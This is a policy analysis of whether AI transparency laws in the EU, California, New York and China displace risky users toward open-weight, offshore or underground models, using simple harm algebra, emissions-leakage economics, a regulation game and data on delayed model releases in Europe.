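# Do transparency rules on compliant AI developers push risky use toward unregulated models?

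## What transparency rules require and which AI systems escape them

Transparency rules for artificial intelligence are legal duties to publish, record, label or explain something about an AI system or its use. They leave the use itself lawful. The European Union, several American states and China have adopted such rules, but the duties vary. One law requires a company to publish its plan for preventing catastrophes, while another requires a company to embed a machine-readable mark in every picture its software makes.

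The rules apply to only some developers. A compliant developer, one that is subject to the rules and follows them, competes with developers that have fewer obligations or ignore the ones they have. Someone planning a fraud might prefer a model from one of those competitors. Displacement means that use moves from a regulated system to an unregulated one because of a rule.

Most of the evidence on displacement concerns access restrictions rather than transparency rules. An access restriction is a refusal, block, ban or withdrawal that stops some people from using a model or some of its abilities. Two European provisions that took effect on 2 December 2026 show the difference. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, companies whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before August had until that day to start marking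 the output as artificial. The regulation also banned, from the same day, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools built for the purpose and general tools that could foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, filters and usage restrictions among the possible safeguards. Users still get the picture they requested under the marking duty, with a hidden signal inside it, but the ban denies them the picture and so gives them an obvious reason to look elsewhere.

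### Publication by developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the clearest example of a law that requires AI developers to publish information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public.

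New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is nearly a copy of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the amendments align the Act with California's and give rulemaking and enforcement to the state's financial regulator. The Act applies from 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind any developer.

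The EU AI Act covers many more models. Its duties for general-purpose models apply, as a rule of thumb, above 10²³ training operations if the model can generate language, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these duties, providers must prepare technical documentation for regulators on request, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and write a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public. Much of the information required under what the EU calls transparency therefore goes to regulators or business customers, and chatbot users don't see it.

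The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that this class begins at 10²⁵ training operations, and the Commission can add models by decision. Providers must notify the Commission, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They must also mitigate the risks they find, which goes beyond transparency. A provider may well do this by making the model refuse certain requests, so the duty can lead to restrictions on access.

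These model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Many other rules are only proposals. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Warnings about how transparency rules will affect users often concern bills that have not become law, which have no legal force and so cannot yet have displaced anyone that way.

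### Records of use

A logging duty seems to be the transparency rule most likely to deter wrongdoers. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The legal category "high-risk" covers systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components in products that EU law already regulates. The log must capture events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system after sale. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the log must at least record the start and end of each use, the database consulted, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

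Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The requirement may therefore not cover logs from a model that runs on somebody else's machine.

None of this is in force. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, citing late technical standards and unready national authorities. Even then, most ordinary chatbot conversations will fall outside the high-risk category. AI companies keep conversations, some of them for 30 days, under their own policies and contracts. The AI Act imposes no standing duty to store what members of the public type, but the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, can order a company under its supervision to retain data needed to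 check compliance.

### Labels, watermarks and explanations

Duties to inform people are the transparency rules most fully in force, and they affect users most directly. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the article divides these duties between providers, who build a system and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in a professional capacity. Providers must ensure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency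 of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a recognised way to comply.

The exceptions leave some risky uses uncovered. Source code does not need a mark, so the marking duty does not affect a person who wants help writing malicious software. Private individuals are not deployers. The European Commission gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, which it treats as outside the Act. The Act does apply if the person regularly earns money from this. A professional fraudster is therefore required to label deepfakes for victims, but is unlikely to do so.

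California's AI Transparency Act, as Curl and Rozenshtein describe it, requires developers of generative models to enable watermarking and provenance data. It applies to systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, set its start date as 2 August 2026.

China's labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued in March 2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. They require a visible label on synthetic content that could mislead people, and an invisible one in the file's metadata. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the service may supply it after explaining the user's own responsibility for labelling, but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Among the laws described here, this is the only one now in force that lets users avoid a visible label on condition that the service records who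 they are.

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets people demand a clear explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system's role in a decision that is based on its output and significantly affects them. The EU has postponed the chapter that contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is not in that chapter, but it depends on those rules, so the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

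### Three ways out

A person who wants to avoid these duties can use an open-weight model, an offshore provider or an underground service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on hardware the developer does not control. An offshore provider runs a service from a jurisdiction where the rules do not apply or nobody enforces them. An underground service sells AI for illegal use or resells access to a lawful model without its developer's permission.

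The EU AI Act covers open-weight models but exempts their developers from some requirements. The European Commission counts offering a model for download as placing it on the EU market, so the developer is a provider under the Act. That provider need not keep technical documentation for authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

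The Act treats a model as open-source only if its licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, the provider does not monetise it, and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The licence may still require credit and comparable terms on redistribution, according to the Act's text as quoted on the Interoperable Europe portal. A downloadable model whose licence forbids certain uses would probably fail this test, so many open-weight models may not qualify.

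The exemption also does not cover models that pose systemic risk. If a laboratory releases a model under a free licence and training took 10²⁴ operations, it only has to publish its summary and adopt a copyright policy. If its next model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the laboratory must provide the full documentation, risk assessment, incident reports and security measures even if the licence is free, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not match the most advanced ones.

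The EU AI Act has a separate exemption for complete open-source AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to Article 50. Under Article 50, a freely licensed image generator must therefore add the same hidden marks to its images as a commercial one. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists this exemption among four open-source provisions, each with its article number.

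California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights and counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it. From January 2027, the state's AB 853 also forbids websites that host model weights from knowingly offering generative systems that lack the required disclosures.

Transparency laws regulate an open-weight model when it is released, but its use afterward is mostly unobserved. The developer has no logs from copies running on other people's computers, and Article 19 of the AI Act requires only logs under the provider's control. People who adapt the model rarely take on duties of their own, because the European Commission treats them as providers only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it asks them to document only the modification. Private users have no duties under the Act.

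The AI Act applies to offshore providers on paper, but it is harder to enforce against them. It covers companies anywhere in the world that place a system on the EU market, and the European Commission confirms that it also covers foreign providers when people use the system's output in the EU. Under the new inspection powers in the EU's amending regulation, AI Office officials can enter business premises "located in the Union", but a company with no office, staff or assets there has little for them to enter or seize. Not every foreign provider is offshore in this sense, since a foreign company that wants European customers has good reason to comply.

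Firms can also avoid a rule without breaking it or leaving the jurisdiction, which is one form of regulatory arbitrage. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways a firm might do this under the AI Act: keep a product outside the law's scope, fit it into an exemption, or get it classified in a less strictly regulated category. The motive is to save on compliance, which, according to estimates cited in the paper, can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. As one precedent, the paper describes how seed producers responded when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms. They turned to radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that fell outside the definition.

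The argument is plausible, but Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little such conduct under the AI Act had been documented when they wrote, so they rely on analogies. The argument also concerns the choices of firms rather than users, and a company that relabels its product to reduce paperwork may keep all its users.

No transparency law exempts underground services. Their operators owe the same labels and documents as anyone else who offers a comparable system on the same market, but they ignore this duty along with the rest of the law. A fine of 3% of turnover does little to deter a seller whose identity and turnover are unknown. When a service resells access to a lawful developer's model, the requests still pass through the developer's servers. The developer may therefore have a record of them, although the account details identify the reseller and not the person typing.

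### Who pays and who notices

A duty can drive a user away only if the user notices it or believes it exists. The last two columns below are inferences from the wording of each duty.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Who bears the cost | Would an ordinary user notice? | Would a wrongdoer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53, RAISE Act) | In force in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York | Large developer | Only by looking for it | Possibly, if curious about what the developer watches for |
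| Model documentation and training summary (AI Act) | In force; older models have until August 2027 | Model provider | No | No |
| Incident reports (SB 53, AI Act) | In force | Developer | No | Hardly, unless the incident is the wrongdoer's own |
| Logs of high-risk systems (AI Act) | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Provider and deployer | Rarely; staff who operate the system might | Yes, if the wrongdoer works for the deployer |
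| Log of people who take unlabelled copies (China) | In force | Service provider | Yes, on asking for such a copy | Yes |
| Notice that a chatbot is a machine (AI Act) | In force | System provider | Yes | Yes, if the plan is to pass the bot off as a person |
| Hidden marks in output (AI Act, California, China) | In force | System provider | Seldom | Yes, if the plan is to pass the content off as real |
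| Visible deepfake label (AI Act) | In force | Professional user | Yes, as a viewer | Yes, but can simply leave it off |
| Explanation of a decision (AI Act) | Probably no effect before December 2027 | Deployer | Yes, after asking for one | Yes, if the deployer has something to hide |

Developers and deployers bear nearly all of the burden of transparency rules. The requirements that a wrongdoer would notice mostly concern deception, where the output is useful only if someone believes it is human or genuine.

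### The displacement claim and the reply to it

The argument that transparency rules displace risky use rests on the few users who do the damage. Most people do not mind a log entry or an invisible mark, but someone preparing a fraud or a forged video has reason to avoid both, because a log can become evidence and a mark can expose the forgery. That person can also switch easily, since open-weight models are free to download and trail the best closed models by months rather than years. The harmless majority would stay with compliant developers, but the dangerous minority would leave, and investigators would lose the records those developers used to hold on them. On this account, a rule can reduce what the authorities know even if every company it binds complies.

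Developers might add to the shift toward unregulated models. If documentation is expensive and a free licence exempts them from part of it, some may release weights they would otherwise have kept private. This part of the claim looks weaker, because the EU exemption excludes monetised models and those with systemic risk, which gives the companies with the most capable models little reason to seek it.

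The reply is that most of these duties play no part in a user's choice of model. Nobody chooses a chatbot by its training summary, and a fraudster does not switch models because the developer has reported to the Office of Emergency Services. The EU's logging duty is not yet in force, and the logs will mainly record how employers, banks and police forces run their systems. Malicious code carries no mark showing that AI generated it. On this view, people leave a compliant developer when its model refuses their requests or the company closes their account, and companies chose to impose those access restrictions before any of these laws applied.

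The reply is incomplete, because disclosure can lead to restrictions. A developer that must publish a safety framework, and in New York must also follow it, may commit in that framework to blocking certain requests. An incident report may prompt it to close accounts. The transparency rule is then part of the reason a user is blocked, even if the user has never heard of it. Wrongdoers may also already avoid large developers because they assume all of them keep records, whatever the law requires. In that case, a new logging duty would displace few people, because those it might have deterred would already have left.

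## When a rule shifts use instead of reducing it: a simple model

Whether a transparency rule reduces or increases harm depends on how many risky users it drives away, where they go, and how it affects the people who stay. The number who leave is therefore not enough to predict the result. The algebra below shows which combinations increase harm. The user figures are illustrative, not estimates.

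### When a user leaves

Someone who chooses a regulated AI system usually gets something from it that the best alternative lacks, such as better answers or easier setup. The money value of that advantage is *a*. A transparency rule adds a burden with a money value of *t*, which may be a higher price, a delay, the exposure of private information or a greater risk of detection. The person stops using the regulated system when *t* is greater than *a*.

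Both amounts differ from person to person. When conversations are logged, t is almost zero for a student. For a fraudster, t is roughly the added chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. If logging raises that chance by two percentage points and the loss is worth €50,000 to the fraudster, t is €1,000. A fraudster who would make €300 more with the regulated model than with a free one will leave, but one who would make €3,000 more will stay.

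A rule moves only the people whose advantage a lies between zero and t. People with a negative a already preferred the alternative before the rule existed. Risky use of unregulated systems therefore doesn't prove displacement, because some or all of it may have happened without the rule. Some people's best alternative is to give up, so they count as leaving but don't continue elsewhere.

Access restrictions fit the same condition, but t is much larger. When a model refuses a request, the user gets no help from it with that task, so its higher quality can't make up for the refusal. A user who faces logging or labeling can still decide that the better model is worth using. Evidence from refusals and bans therefore probably overstates how many people would leave because of a transparency rule.

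Leaving a compliant developer has costs too. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, points out that open-weight models replace the fee for a commercial service with the cost of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. A cheaper model that suggests more possible flaws, fewer of them real, may save money at one stage but waste it at another. Customers of unofficial resellers may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers carried the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

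### Counting the harm

Suppose that N risky users of a regulated system cause harm r each. After a new rule, D of them leave. A share L of those who leave, the leakage rate, continue on an unregulated system and cause harm u each, while the others give up. Among the people who stay, monitoring cuts harm by a fraction m. The change in total harm is

L·D·u − D·r − m·r·(N − D)

The first term is the new harm on unregulated systems. The second is the harm that the people who left used to cause on the regulated system, and the third is the harm that monitoring prevents among those who stay.

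Suppose 1,000 risky users of a regulated system cause one unit of harm each, and a rule makes 200 of them leave. With a leakage rate of 0.8, 160 of those 200 continue elsewhere. If each now causes 1.5 units of harm because nobody can interrupt them, they cause 240 units in total, 40 more than all 200 caused before they left. If monitoring also cuts harm by 30% among the 800 who stay, their harm falls from 800 units to 560. Total harm then falls from 1,000 units to 800.

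If monitoring has no effect, the last term is zero and harm rises by 40. The break-even value of m is 0.05, so in this example the rule offsets the displacement if it prevents only 5% of the harm among those who stay. The table shows the effect of varying the other quantities.

| Case (N = 1,000 and r = 1 throughout) | D | L | u | m | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 200 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −200 |
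| Monitoring has no effect | 200 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | +40 |
| Everyone who leaves continues elsewhere | 200 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −140 |
| Most continue, on a weaker system | 200 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −56 |
| Fewer continue, on a far more dangerous system | 200 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0 | +120 |
| Most of the risky users leave | 700 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | +50 |

The leakage rate alone doesn't determine whether harm rises or falls. Harm falls in one case with 90% leakage and rises in another with 40%. When monitoring has no effect, harm rises only if L·u is greater than r, so the effect of leakage depends on how much more harm people do after they move. When monitoring has an effect, the number who stay also matters. In the starting example, harm would fall even if everyone who left carried on elsewhere.

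There are good reasons to think u could be larger than r. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it after discovering a danger, while copies of an open-weight model spread irreversibly. Users can also switch off separate safety tools or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But u could also be smaller than r, since an unregulated model may be less capable and users have to spend time running it themselves. Which effect is larger depends on the task. A less capable model is good enough to write a scam message but might not be for a novel attack on a well-defended network.

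How people use the information determines m. A log that nobody reads prevents harm only if users believe that somebody might read it. That belief also makes people leave, so D and m tend to rise together. The worst case is a duty that wrongdoers fear but investigators ignore, because it drives away the cautious wrongdoers and catches none of the others. When a developer closes an account, the banned user may move to an unregulated system, so m should include only harm that the ban prevents altogether.

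Users hardly notice most publication duties, so D and m are both close to zero for these duties. If such a duty changes total harm, it does so mainly by changing what the developer does.

### If the riskiest users leave first

The formula gives every risky user the same r, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that the 200 people who leave had caused three units of harm each, and the 800 who stay cause half a unit each. Total harm before the rule is still 1,000 units. If moving raises each leaver's harm by 50%, as before, the 160 who continue now cause 4.5 units each, or 720 in all. The regulated system loses the leavers' 600 units, and monitoring prevents 30% of the remaining 400, or 120. That 720-unit reduction is exactly offset by the harm the leavers cause elsewhere. With the same number of leavers and the same leakage rate, the rule now produces no net reduction in harm, compared with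 200 units before.

It gets worse if the most dangerous users are also the most persistent. With a leakage rate of 1, harm rises by 180.

However, the calculation assumes that the unregulated system lets dangerous people do proportionately more damage. Suppose it is too weak for this, and nobody can cause more than 1.5 units of harm with it. The 160 people who continue then cause 240 units instead of 720, and total harm falls by 480. In that case, the riskiest users leaving first is a benefit, because they lost the tool that made them so dangerous. Losing the riskiest users to unregulated systems is therefore a serious problem mainly where those systems are good enough for what those users want to do.

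It is also unclear who would leave first. Wrongdoers have the largest t because they have the most to fear from a record. Those with the most ambitious plans may also have the largest a because they need the best model available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes expertise, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. An amateur with bad intentions is more likely to stay, give up or pay an underground service.

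### Lessons from emissions leakage

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control. A law may charge some factories or power stations for their emissions but not cover others in another state or country. The regulated firms' costs rise and they produce less. Their exempt rivals then produce more, and the resulting increase in the rivals' emissions is called leakage.

Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, analysed this for an industry with a limited number of competing firms. A 2007 draft of the paper has the derivation. Each firm chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce, and the regulated ones must buy a permit for every unit they emit. With F₁ regulated firms, F₀ exempt firms and F firms in total, leakage is

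τ·F₁·F₀·e₁·e₀ / ((F + 1)·b)

Here τ is the permit price, e₁ and e₀ are the average emissions per unit of output at regulated and exempt firms, and b measures how steeply the market price falls as output grows. Leakage is larger when permits are expensive, when either group emits a lot per unit of output, and when demand responds strongly to price. It is also generally larger in more competitive industries, where a firm loses more of its customers when its costs rise.

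Total emissions can rise above their level without any regulation if the exempt firms are dirty enough. If all regulated firms emit at the same rate, Fowlie's equations imply that exempt firms replace a fraction F₀/(F₀ + 1) of the output that regulated firms give up. With four exempt firms (F₀ = 4), the fraction is 0.8, so total emissions rise if those firms emit more than 1.25 times as much per unit as the regulated ones. This is the same condition as L·u > r in the model of risky users. With a leakage rate of 0.8 and no benefit from monitoring, harm rises once u is more than 1.25 times r.

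The two conditions match because firms in Fowlie's model have fixed emissions per unit of output. The regulation therefore works only by moving production from one firm to another, which corresponds to m = 0. A rule that also makes the regulated activity less harmful can still reduce total harm at much higher levels of leakage.

Fowlie applied the model to a cap on greenhouse gases from California's electricity supply. In the published version, a cap that exempts out-of-state producers achieves about a third of the reduction of a complete cap, at more than twice the cost per ton. The 2007 draft estimated that increased emissions from exempt producers would offset 62–65% of the regulated firms' cuts. Total emissions would still fall by about 3%, compared with 9–10% under complete regulation.

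A rule that reduces harm can still be a bad policy overall. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, found that in the American cement industry, leakage and the market power of domestic producers can together turn even a correctly priced emissions charge into a net loss for society. An AI rule may likewise reduce harm slightly but cost more than the reduction is worth.

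Fowlie also found that incomplete regulation can produce lower emissions than complete regulation when the exempt firms are cleaner than the regulated ones, because it shifts production toward the cleaner firms. An exemption for AI services that can do little damage might work in the same way. If a rule moves someone from a powerful regulated model to a weak exempt one, it has shifted their use but still made the public safer.

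Dávila and Walther (2024), in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*, develop a broader theory that covers any regulator that cannot reach everyone. They show that, to judge a small change in a rule, the regulator needs to know how strongly the unregulated activity responds when the rule on the regulated activity tightens. It also needs to know, for each activity, the gap between the harm it does to others and the regulatory burden it already bears. If the unregulated activity is a substitute for the regulated one and does uncorrected harm, the best rule is usually milder than it would be without leakage, though not necessarily zero.

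Dávila and Walther's main example is US mortgage lending, where shadow banks (lenders outside bank regulation) do more than half of the business. They calculate from earlier estimates that tightening banks' leverage rules by one percentage point reduces banks' mortgage investment by 5% and increases shadow banks' by 4%. Since shadow banks have the larger share of the market, they must replace more than 80 cents of every dollar that banks stop lending. Dávila and Walther still conclude that a slightly stricter rule would be beneficial unless banks are already severely over-regulated or shadow banks' lending does considerably more harm to others than banks' lending does.

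The comparison with AI is weakest on costs. A permit makes each additional unit of electricity more expensive, so regulated firms raise prices and lose customers, whereas a safety framework costs the same however many people use the model. In standard economic theory, such a fixed cost does not change what existing firms charge, although it may keep a small firm out of the market. Emissions theory therefore gives little reason to expect publication duties to drive users away through higher prices. It fits logs and identity checks better because they add a burden with each use, but much of that burden falls on users as a loss of privacy rather than a higher price.

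### A game in which a weak rule lowers safety

Rules can also change the behaviour of firms they do not bind, even when no users switch models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The generalist first brings the technology to a safety level s₀. The specialist then raises the safety level to s₁ and sells the product. The generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, and the specialist receives the rest. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

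In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in. Their profits are

Generalist: δ·R·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)·R·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

R is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. A firm's costs rise with the square of its effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

Let R, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the firms share revenue equally. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because beyond that point its costs rise faster than its half of the revenue. The generalist also invests 0.25, for the same reason. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

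Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the 0.50 it reaches without the rule. The generalist can now invest nothing. The specialist must then raise safety from 0 to 0.49 alone, which costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the investment is still barely worthwhile. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, a generalist that invested nothing would have earned only 0.125, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

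A drop of 0.01 is small, but a lower floor can cause a larger drop. With these values, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 would reduce it by almost a quarter from the level the market had provided. Below 0.375, the generalist does not gain by cutting its effort. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety unless it is so demanding that the firms withdraw.

The problem remains when Laufer and colleagues let the firms agree on their revenue shares after learning of the 0.49 rule, choosing the split that maximises their joint profit. The generalist then receives about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, but the product still ends up at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist backfires for every division of revenue that gives both firms a share.

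Requirements for both firms work better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, with equal shares, the product's safety doubles from 0.50 to 1 and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would have liked this outcome without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its part unless a rule required it.

A second version of the game adds performance, so firms divide their effort between safety and capability. One example has a single generalist and three specialists in different fields. A safety floor of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields and in total. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the generalist makes safety higher than it would be without regulation, and performance is no lower. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring is possible whenever costs have this quadratic form and both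 firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. Backfiring does not occur when the regulation applies only to the generalist.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to food safety. If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, the suppliers have a reason to relax their own checks. Laufer cautions that the model is "not a measure of any existing law".

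That caution matters for transparency rules because the game includes safety floors but not disclosure. A developer can satisfy a duty to publish, record or label without making its product safer. The mechanism could apply to disclosure only if one firm cut its own safety effort because another had to keep records or explain decisions. A model developer might conceivably stop looking for misuse because the companies building on its model had to log their systems, but the paper does not analyse this possibility.

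The game also has no unregulated rival, so a specialist cannot switch to another developer's open-weight model and customers cannot switch to a foreign service. The revised paper leaves competition between several generalists or specialists to future research. Backfiring in this game therefore differs from displacement, because safety falls even though everyone keeps using the same product.

Two further assumptions make the game a poor description of deliberate misuse. The first is that revenue always rises with safety, but a customer who wants help with a crime would pay more for a model with fewer safeguards. The second is that the specialist can only add to the safety it inherits. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can degrade a model's safety, especially when its weights are open, but they leave that case for further analysis. That case matters most for displacement, because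 a person who downloads a model to strip out its safeguards lowers its safety below s₀.

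## Publication duties and the decisions of developers

A duty to publish affects users mainly through how the developer responds. The developer might raise its prices, delay a model's release in some countries, leave a market or move to a place without the duty. It might also build or package its models so that the duty never applies. Any of these responses could leave users with worse options among regulated models, and some users might then try an unregulated one.

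### The cost of compliance

Estimates of the burden that publication duties place on frontier developers are rough, and most predate the laws now in force. The closest official figure comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Companies with the most advanced models or the largest computing clusters would have had to report to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter and answer any follow-up questions within 30 days. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the bureau expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 reported.

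Industry associations objected that the figure was much too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers at a company under the rule. They estimated that compliance would take 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year. Even 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers.

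Building a frontier model costs far more. The European Commission puts the cost of a training run at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in the tens of millions. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft of California's law, cites expert estimates in the high tens of millions of dollars for a run at that law's threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $41 million and quotes a forecast of about $1 billion for frontier models trained in 2024. The executive's highest figure is 2% of GPT-4's training cost and less than 0.1% of $1 billion. It is also about 0.16% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's heaviest duties apply.

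The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance in Europe would cost a similar share, 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The organisation was arguing for stricter rules and made its estimate before the Act was final, but it assumed the most demanding requirements then under discussion.

Some larger cost estimates cover the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems, not the publication duties of frontier developers. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which expected a high-risk system to cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year after that. This would be a significant expense for a small company whose only product is a hiring tool.

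Smaller developers can still face the heavier model duties, because the EU presumes systemic risk from computing power alone, regardless of revenue. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that compliance costs are rising significantly for models that are much smaller than the best-known ones but exceed the computing threshold or may soon do so.

These costs give a large developer little reason to raise prices, especially since they do not grow with use. A mistake could cost far more than the paperwork. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, more than 350 times the executive's highest estimate. A developer that is unsure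 how the Commission will interpret a rule might hold back a release, even if compliance is cheap.

### Delayed and withheld releases

The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. The study covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

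The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, or about 41 and 26 releases. The study reports 68 cases in total, so it presumably counts a release twice if it was affected in both places. It tentatively attributes 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

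Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, particularly its rules on training on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text products. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

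*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, among the reasons most often given for late launches in Europe. GovAI found no strong evidence that either law had delayed a model. Data protection law limits what a company may do with personal data, whereas a publication duty lets the company carry on as long as it reports. The 56 cases therefore provide little evidence of how developers respond to a duty to publish.

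Europeans also rarely had to wait for the best model available. GovAI found no such delay in the UK and one in the EU, where the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European software developers could connect to the model as soon as American ones could. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies withheld no public release from either market. However, they reserved some models for selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI therefore suggests that American security policy may now be the greater barrier.

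The study cannot settle the question for the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models applied during only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the period had ended. The study also leaves out Apple, Microsoft and every Chinese developer. It relies on public sources for the reasons behind each delay, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator. It counts releases, not users, so it cannot show whether anyone turned to an open-weight or offshore model while waiting.

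Other accounts blame European regulation more broadly but are less specific. Fortune (2025) lists OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as launches that Europe's laws had delayed. The list dates from January 2025, seven months before the AI Act placed any duty on general-purpose models, so at most the companies were anticipating those duties. TechRepublic quotes Howley, a critic of the Act's implementation, who says that "some companies" are already delaying launches because the path to compliance is unclear. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, but that is a much smaller step than leaving the market.

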